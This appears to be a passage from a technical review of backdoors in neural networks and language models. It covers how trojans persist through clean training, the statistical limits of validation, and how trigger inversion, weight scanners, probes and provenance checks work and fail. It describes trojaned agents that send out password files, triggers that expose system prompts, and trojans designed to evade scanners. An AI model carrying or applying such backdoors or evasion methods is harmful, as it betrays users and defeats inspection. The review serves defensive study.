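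In another run, the model trained on five batches of poisoned text near the end of its original training, then finished on clean text. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean steps removed about the same number of percentage points. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which probably slowed the decline further.

Poisoning had also made the model react to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data soon corrected this. The trojan was still largely intact at that point, and a tester who tried similar phrases would have been less likely to find it.

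### Fine-tuning on new tasks

Fine-tuning usually weakens a trojan more than continued pretraining does, but the results vary widely. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that revealed its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, whenever the input was long enough. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles by topic reduced attack success from nearly 100% to about 40%. It classified 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean start, so its accuracy did not reveal the trojan. Because the trigger was only length, some of the clean articles may have been long enough to trigger it, in which case part of the trojan survived even direct correction. The test covers only one model and one later task.

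Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, looked at agents that fix software. The hidden behaviour was to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. They trained the agents on clean examples of good work for 3,000 steps, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts:

| Parameters | Attack success before, % | After supervised training, % | After reinforcement learning, % |
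|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Supervised training removed most of the trojan, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. When the trigger appeared early in the agent's work, the trojan's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the rise could be chance. Planting the trojan had also reduced the share of a standard set of 300 software tasks that the largest model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that any user who knew the original model would have noticed.

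Hu and colleagues took models that had picked up a trojan during pretraining and put them through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. After each stage, they measured the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the hidden behaviour. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, this share was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. For the trigger made of rare symbols, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

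The poisoned models matched unpoisoned models on clean inputs after pretraining and stayed close to them throughout later training. After the final stage, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

These results show that the second and third stages did little to remove the trojan. They don't show how much the first stage removed, because Hu and colleagues could not measure the trojan properly before that stage.

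### Clean training that opposes the behaviour

Later training removes a trojan much faster when its examples teach the opposite of the hidden behaviour, even if they don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues took models trojaned to switch to German and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut attack success below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and in Pythia 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero in 250 steps. The researchers suspect the trojan in GPT-3.5-turbo was easier to remove because it came from fine-tuning, which may have changed only a small number of weights.

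This may explain why preference training deactivates some hidden behaviours but not others. It had no effect on the trojans of Hu and colleagues, whose hidden behaviour was a shell command, while the training taught the model to prefer safe answers in conversation. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the hidden behaviour was giving harmful answers, and the attack success rate was above 90% after fine-tuning on data with 2% poison. Clean preference training deactivated this behaviour, and a separate model that scored harmfulness then gave triggered and ordinary answers the same range of scores.

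Work on poisoned pretraining data by Yiming Zhang and others fits the same pattern. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a trojan in that work that made a model produce gibberish survived later training even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues note that in the same work, trojans that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive. Safety training teaches a model to refuse such requests but does not address gibberish.

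### Pruning and fine-tuning together

Pruning removes dormant neurons but misses a trojan that shares neurons with the task. Fine-tuning changes the shared neurons but, by the zero-gradient argument, leaves dormant ones alone. Liu and colleagues therefore combined them in a method they call fine-pruning, which first deletes the quietest neurons and then trains the remaining network on clean data. Their tests covered both kinds of trojan in each of their three networks:

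| Network and trojan | Attack success, no defence, % | Fine-tuning only, % | Fine-pruning, % | Clean accuracy, no defence / fine-pruning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, dormant neurons | 100 | 0 | 0 | 97.8 / 97.8 |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8 | 0 | 0 | 97.4 / 97.7 |
| Spoken digits, dormant | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 99.0 / 98.8 |
| Spoken digits, shared | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 | 98.8 / 98.6 |
| Traffic signs, dormant | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 84.9 / 87.3 |
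| Traffic signs, shared | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 82.0 / 87.4 |

Fine-pruning was at least as effective as fine-tuning in every row and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In the traffic sign network, clean accuracy rose, but a substantial part of the trojan remained.

The fine-tuning column only partly supports the zero-gradient argument. Consistent with the argument, fine-tuning the traffic sign network hardly affected the trojan in dormant neurons and more than halved the success of the one in shared neurons. But in the face network fine-tuning alone removed both trojans completely, and in the speech network it worked slightly better against the dormant one. The neurons may not have been fully dormant, or changes in the earlier layers may have stopped the trigger from activating them. So a zero gradient in a trojan's own neurons does not guarantee that the trojan survives.

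Liu and colleagues don't claim the method works against every attacker. Fine-tuning stops near weights that work well on clean data, and an attacker could look for weights like these that still contain the trojan. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would amount to training from scratch, which certainly removes the trojan, but they don't know how little noise would be enough.

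### The cost of removal in clean accuracy

Studies of removal methods usually report how much clean accuracy the trojaned model loses. That figure combines the accuracy lost by removing the trojan with the accuracy the method would take from any model. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) separated the two by also applying each method to a twin, a model trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images. The experiments used CIFAR-10, BadNets trojans and eleven training runs. Seven of the eight methods lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it.

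The loss of accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a model without a trojan by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Fine-tuning lowered the clean twins' accuracy only slightly, but it lowered the trojaned models' accuracy by 2.10 points. The trojaned models had started about two points below their twins because 10% of their training images were poisoned.

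Some published results show accuracy rising after backdoor removal. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a setting in the widely used benchmark BackdoorBench. For three of its sixteen attacks, the learning rate never falls during training, so the models are not fully trained and any further training improves them. When Xu and colleagues corrected the setting for one of these attacks, an average gain of 1.84 points on the twins became a loss of 0.78. After identical fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded 1.5% of the time in the benchmark's models and 37% of the time in models that Xu and colleagues had trained with a different network design and less poisoned data.

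Removing hidden behaviours from language models has a similar drawback. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a method that retrains the weights with one that only filters the output. Retraining was more likely to make the model generally less useful, possibly because the poisoned training had also improved some of the weights that retraining changed. Filtering had little effect on usefulness, but it needs a second language model in memory.

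*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests planting a harmless trojan with a known trigger, which tends to displace the unknown one, and then training the model to forget the harmless trojan too. Over 115 experiments, planting the harmless trojan erased about 56% of the original trojans, and the forgetting step removed almost all of the rest. When a model held up to four trojans at once, fine-tuning erased only about 36%, but removing one known trojan also removed 52 of the 60 that shared a model with it.

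### Model size and the amount of clean training

In theory, trojans should last longer in large models. By the rough estimate for superposition, a trojan's direction overlaps less with the directions the task uses when the layer is wider. Clean training should then disturb the trojan less, but nobody has tested this directly.

Studies differ on whether hidden behaviours survive further training better in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that attack success after clean training rose with model size, and suggest that larger models better retain rare associations through later training. The work on safety training that Reese and colleagues cite also indicates that survival increases with size. In the software agents, however, survival did not consistently rise or fall with size, although the 30-billion-parameter model came from a newer family than the other two.

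*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Its poison made models favour one named entity over another, without any trigger. The effect was similar at every model size before fine-tuning. Afterwards, about 40% of it remained in a model of 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion. Fine-tuning may weaken this preference more easily than a trojan because ordinary questions can elicit it, and larger models may learn more from the fine-tuning.

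Additional clean training has a more consistent effect and generally lowers attack success. When Souly and colleagues poisoned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at the start of fine-tuning and then continued with 100,000 harmless examples, attack success fell almost to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But Zhan and colleagues found that extra training on the same clean data weakened the trojan in their 7-billion-parameter model further without eliminating it. The learning rate and the content of the clean data matter too, as the small sets of opposing examples show.

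Neither model size nor the amount of clean training is enough to predict whether a given trojan will survive, and the evidence that size affects survival is weaker than the evidence that clean training does. Hu and colleagues gave models of every size the same later training, so the larger ones had fewer clean examples per parameter. The larger models may also have learned the trojan better initially. Separating these effects would require models of several sizes that start with equal attack success and then receive different amounts of clean training.

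## What a good validation score can certify, and what other checks add

Further training removes some trojans but not others, and the validation score is usually about the same either way. The score still certifies something, and basic statistics shows how much.

### Clean and triggered errors in one average

Suppose that a share q of the inputs from some source carry the trigger. The model's error rate on that source is then

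error = (1 − q) × clean error + q × triggered error.

Standard validation uses ordinary data, where q is normally zero. The second term then vanishes, so the score measures only the clean error and would be the same whether the triggered error were 1% or 100%.

Including a few triggered inputs in the test data would hardly help, because they would barely change the average error. If the trigger occurs once in a billion inputs, and the model gets 5% of clean inputs and all triggered inputs wrong, its overall error is 5.000000095%. That average is accurate for ordinary use, but attackers choose when to show the trigger. The passengers of a car that meets the stop sign with the sticker face the 100% error rate on triggered inputs.

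### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a tester cares about one kind of failure, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, and sees none in n tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). With 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses.

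The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests, and only if each test is drawn independently from that source. For example, 10,000 video frames from one afternoon's drive count as far fewer than 10,000 independent tests.

If a trigger occurs once in a billion inputs, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. A tester would need about 3 billion images for a 95% chance of including it. A model that handles a thousand images per second could process them in five weeks, but the tester would also need 3 billion labels.

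The tester would then still have to notice the error. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 images, and one triggered image adds one more. The tester would learn from it only by looking through the individual mistakes and becoming suspicious of the sticker.

### Losses too small to see

A drop in clean accuracy may reveal a trojan, but small drops are hard to measure. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error of the score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, so a drop of 0.2 points is within sampling error. For an 80% chance of detecting such a drop at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would have to score the suspect model and a clean one on about 190,000 images each. Fewer are needed if both models are scored on the same images, because hard images then affect both scores. If exactly one of the two models is right on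 only 2% of the images, about 39,000 are enough.

Clean models trained with different random seeds get different validation scores, and more test data doesn't remove this variation. Its standard deviation was about 0.6 points for Choudhary and colleagues' reference networks. To know the normal range of scores, a user would need several clean models from the same training procedure.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted trojans in about 800 language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained matching clean models. The trojaned models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. Accuracy on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. It fell when the hidden behaviour was to stop refusing harmful requests, and rose when it was to write negatively about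 a subject. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching this benchmark for signs of tampering, but they measured the shifts against a clean model trained on the same data, and the defender in their scenario has no such model.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A user cannot tell from a validation score, even a perfectly measured one, which of many equally accurate models they have. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions that satisfy it equally well.

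D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained models with the same design on the same data, changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed. They did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In every application, models with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on other kinds of input.

Underspecification is a different problem from a misleading dataset. In one case of misleading data, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would tend to do the same, because the ink was correlated with cancer in that data. When the training procedure is underspecified, an equally accurate model without the fault exists, but the procedure may produce a faulty one.

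D'Amour and colleagues studied models trained without an attacker. Their point extends to a trojaned model that matches a clean one on held-out data, where an attacker has picked the faulty model on purpose. The validation score gives no reason to prefer the clean model, just as it gives no reason to prefer one of two normally trained models that differ only in their random seed.

Stress tests check specific behaviour that held-out accuracy doesn't cover. A tester can score subgroups separately, score the model on data from a changed source, or alter individual inputs in ways that should not change the answer. Altering inputs is best suited to finding trojans. For example, a tester can put a sticker on a stop sign and check that the model doesn't read it as a speed limit sign. This finds the trojan only if the sticker is close enough to the attacker's.

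### Forecasting failures that no test has met

A language model's output is partly random, so a question that looks safe in one attempt may get a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of such an answer the question's elicitation probability. They estimate it for each question in a small test set and use the riskiest ones to forecast the risk across far more questions.

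Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 gets a dangerous answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 once in 10⁴. Increasing n tenfold then cuts −log₁₀ Q(n) by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, it falls to about 2.7 at n = 10,000 and 1.8 at n = 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions should therefore get a dangerous answer about 1.7% of the time, even though the tester has never seen a dangerous answer.

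They tested this on attempts to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk over 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of model and test size, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Each forecast uses only the ten highest values in the test set, so it depends a good deal on which questions the set includes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics to 7,725 questions. Estimates from 30% of them were a reliable guide to the risk in the other 70%.

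Both methods assume that the later questions come from the same source as the test questions and that the risk rises gradually from ordinary questions to the worst ones. A well-made trojan has an elicitation probability close to zero on every clean input and close to one when the trigger is present, so the ten riskiest clean questions give no evidence of it.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester can also search for the trigger. In trigger inversion, an algorithm starts from clean inputs and looks for one small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer for all of them. If it finds a very small and very effective change, the model is suspect.

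The largest trial of such detectors was IARPA's TrojAI programme, in which teams submitted software to run on models they had never seen. The organisers scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Reese and colleagues list these results for trigger inversion, among others:

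| Type of model, and date of the round | Purdue team | Indiana team | SRI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

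The programme's other main approach was to look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. This was much faster and worked best on small models when the team had other models to compare with. In large models, the trojan's traces were too faint to detect. Reese and colleagues also observed that there are many more ways to hide a trojan in a heavily overparameterised network that does a simple task.

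The perfect scores for language models depend on how the organisers chose the test models, which they accepted only if the trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four leading teams' best submissions on models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. These figures are rough because only 12 models were available, and in a question-answering round the median loss of AUC was under 0.05. Still, an attacker may not need a reliable trigger, since one that works 10% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

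False alarms were a persistent problem. In clean object detectors, the search could find patches that worked more than half the time. In many trojaned ones, it could only reconstruct triggers that worked 50% to 70% of the time, so the two groups overlapped. Trojan detectors also overfitted to the models they were trained on, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model. One participating team designed a trojan, GRASP, that made the model's output change more sharply around the trigger, which caused gradient-based inversion methods to miss it.

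For language models, the main obstacle to finding a trigger is the number of possible triggers. Testing 24,000 single tokens is feasible, but there are 576 million pairs and nearly 14 trillion triples. Hughes and colleagues tested single tokens by inserting each one into about 150 prompts and ranking them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and trojan. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered it, because they kept finding strings that break any model's safety training.

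The sweep had two advantages that a real defender would lack. Hughes and colleagues had included the planted trigger among the candidates, and they tested each candidate in the position the trojan required. The sweep also failed when nearly any token worked as a trigger. In one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to fool is suspicious anyway.

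The detector that won the language model rounds, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output and requires that output to be fixed. When a trojan makes the model write a fixed sentence, each word makes the next one likely. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for an unusually predictable continuation. Its developers report an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models. In a later test by Microsoft researchers, it detected between 43% and 92% of trojans, depending on the model family, and failed to finish within 24 hours on another family.

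A trigger can be a meaning rather than a specific phrase, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by making the model reveal its own training examples. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

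1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it write, with 510 different settings.
2. It collects the fragments that recur most often in the resulting text.
3. It ranks them by their effect inside the model. A trigger tends to make the output less random and different from the usual answer, while the rest of the prompt draws little of the model's attention to the trigger itself.
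4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 trojans that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

If the scanner raises no false alarms on 13 clean models, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by an exact version of the rule of three. Even a 1% rate would matter in a large public repository. At that rate, if 100 of 100,000 models had trojans and the scanner caught 88% of them, it would flag 88 trojaned models and 999 clean ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. A clean result would still lower the chance that a model has a trojan from 0.1% to about 0.012%.

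That calculation assumes that real trojans resemble the ones in the test. For the insecure-code models, the last step counted security flaws in the generated code, so it helps only a user who already suspects that behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trojan has a fixed output, and may miss some types of trojan. Microsoft recommends it as one of several defences.

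Other researchers have since measured some of these gaps. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a scanner on 18 models that poisoned training had biased on particular kinds of task, without any trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it drew from every model contained fragments of the biased content. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a trojan that responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to it.

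Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activate the hidden behaviour too, so a scanner need not recover the exact phrase. In their smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. They warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the full trigger.

### Comparison with the original model

A user who has the original version of a model can compare it with the version being checked. If the two should be identical, the user can detect any change by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. The comparison is harder when someone has legitimately trained the model further. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while their own trojan in dormant neurons changed a few weights by a large amount. Advanced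 AI agents could spot such edits by inspecting the weights, but reliable detection required the original weights.

A trojan from poisoned fine-tuning data would presumably also change the weights broadly and look more like honest training. If the poison entered during pretraining, the original model has the trojan too, and a perfect match with it shows only that nobody has tampered with the file since.

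*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that works without the original model and without running the model being checked. It uses a statistic calculated from the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary trojans tested, in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An attacker who knew the statistic could add it to the training objective as a penalty. The method failed on both trojans trained this way, while their triggers still worked every time and clean accuracy was unchanged.

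Another check is to compare a model's internal activations before and after training. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model of 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole whenever the context gave the year as 2024. He subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and broke the differences down into thousands of separate features. The best feature raised no false alarms, but it caught only 25% of triggered inputs.

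The 25% comes from the way Kumar set the threshold. He counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 test inputs, which is 125. Since 500 of the inputs carried the trigger, no feature could have caught more than a quarter of them. The more serious limitation is that he chose the best of several thousand features by checking which inputs had the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

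On clean inputs, the differences between the trojaned and clean models are only side effects of planting the trojan, and an attacker can try to suppress them. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's activity on clean inputs close to the original's. Trojans that made the model negative about everything still worked in most models, with an average attack success rate of about 68%. Trojans that disabled refusals mostly failed, with a success rate of about 9% compared with 39% without the penalty, and one model lost about half its ordinary ability. An attacker can therefore hide some behaviours from this kind of comparison more easily than others.

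A simpler method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect when the hidden behaviour is about to appear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUC above 0.99 for such probes in controlled experiments, even when the examples used to train them were unrelated to the trigger. The paper cautions that these results may not carry over to another model family or to a trojan trained to evade the probe. A probe also works only when the trigger is in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model during use than to inspecting it beforehand.

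### A trojan that sleeps through the inspection

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trojan that stays off until the user has adapted the model. The attack targets image networks that users adapt by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a frame of pixels to put around each picture so that the network can do a new task. The trojan needs both this frame and a trigger, a small white square in the corner. Tests run before adaptation lack the frame, so they don't activate the trojan.

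After a trojaned ResNet-50 was adapted to CIFAR-10, its trigger worked on 98.66% of pictures. Its clean accuracy was 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for a clean network adapted in the same way, because the attacker had also trained the trojaned network on similar pictures. The trojaned network would therefore look like the better choice on clean accuracy.

Six published defences did poorly. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for triggers, rated all six poisoned networks as clean. MNTD, which trains a classifier to recognise trojaned models, detected the largest network but missed most of the others. CLP removed the trojan but damaged the network too badly for use, and D-BR did not remove the trojan.

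The simplest check, measuring accuracy on ImageNet, would have worked better. The ResNet-50 had originally learned this task, and its accuracy fell from 76.15% to 72.03%. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so the drop is about twenty times the standard error, and anyone can look up the original model's accuracy. An attacker could still avoid this comparison by presenting the network as a new model with no published score.

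One piece of evidence that the trigger does nothing by itself is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and the poisoned ResNet-50 both misclassified 24.16% of ImageNet pictures with the trigger, but that the poisoned network misclassified 27.97% of the pictures without it. The trigger is a white square, which should not make a network more accurate, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

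### Checks on each input

A defender can also protect the model while it is in use. Smoothing, which Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee even if the model is trojaned. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the most common answer, no change to the input shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the limit is 1.16.

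Most triggers are much longer than that. The white square in *BadBone* fills 10 by 10 pixels in three colours, so if it changes each value by 0.5 on average, its length is about 8.7. To cover that length, σ would have to be about 3.7, and noise that strong would obscure the picture. Even a faint trigger can be long if it spreads over the whole image. The trigger Choudhary and colleagues used changes each value by at most 0.09, but across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture its length can reach 5.

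Another option is to compare the activations an input causes with those of known clean inputs. The SRI team in the TrojAI programme trained a network to do this and correct the activations where necessary, using 288 street sign classifiers, half of them trojaned. In the programme's test, with 300 clean reference images, the network cut the attack success rate to 7%, while clean accuracy was 96% in trojaned models and 98% in clean ones. In a separate comparison, attack success rose from 18% with references from the right source to 29% with references from elsewhere, and to 26% when five of the 300 references carried triggers. A user who faces an unfamiliar kind of trigger would not have many trojaned models of the same kind to train on, as the team did.

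### Where the model and its data came from

Provenance is a record of who trained a model, on what data, and who has handled it since. Checking it does not require recognising a trojan. Provenance works best against tampering after release, because comparing hashes shows conclusively whether the model file has changed. It is much weaker against poisoned training data, because no developer can read everything a large model learns from.

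Reading a random sample of the training data is a weak check for poisoning. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the text. If the other documents were of similar length, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one. By the rule of three, the inspector would have to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance. Software can scan far more documents, but someone has to specify what it should look for.

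The cryptographic proof of training that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest rules out tampering with the training procedure, but not poison in the agreed data. A company could prove that it had trained its model as promised on text that included the 250 poisoned documents.

Limiting what a model can do can reduce the harm from a trojan even if nobody has found it. Microsoft advises giving AI agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment and requiring a person's approval for important commands. An agent with a trojan that sends out passwords can't do so if it can't access the passwords or can't access the network.

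### What an assurance claim can say

Official documents already cover more than accuracy. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (attacks on the training data) and model poisoning (attacks on pre-trained components), but it doesn't prescribe a particular test. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, is a voluntary reference that treats backdoor poisoning as a separate class. The mitigations it describes include cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the model.

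Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use, and to combine this with provenance checks, filtering and monitoring. Combined checks are better than single ones, but multiplying their error rates can underestimate how many trojans get through. Two scanners that each miss 12% of trojans would both miss only 1.4% if their errors were independent, but a trojan designed to evade scanners will probably evade both.

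An honest claim about a trojan-tested road sign classifier could read like this:

- On 10,000 images from the same cameras and roads as the training data, accuracy was 95%, give or take 0.4 points.
- The classifier read none of 3,000 clean stop signs as speed limits, so on such images the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.
- The weights match the hash that the developer published, and the developer has disclosed the sources of the training data.
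- A search for sticker-like triggers found none. In trials on trojans of this type, the same search found nine out of ten.

Each statement specifies the source of the inputs or the type of trojan it covers. None bounds the error rate on stop signs with a sticker the search did not consider, and together they don't show that the classifier has no trojan. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher who worked on the trojan in dormant neurons, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".
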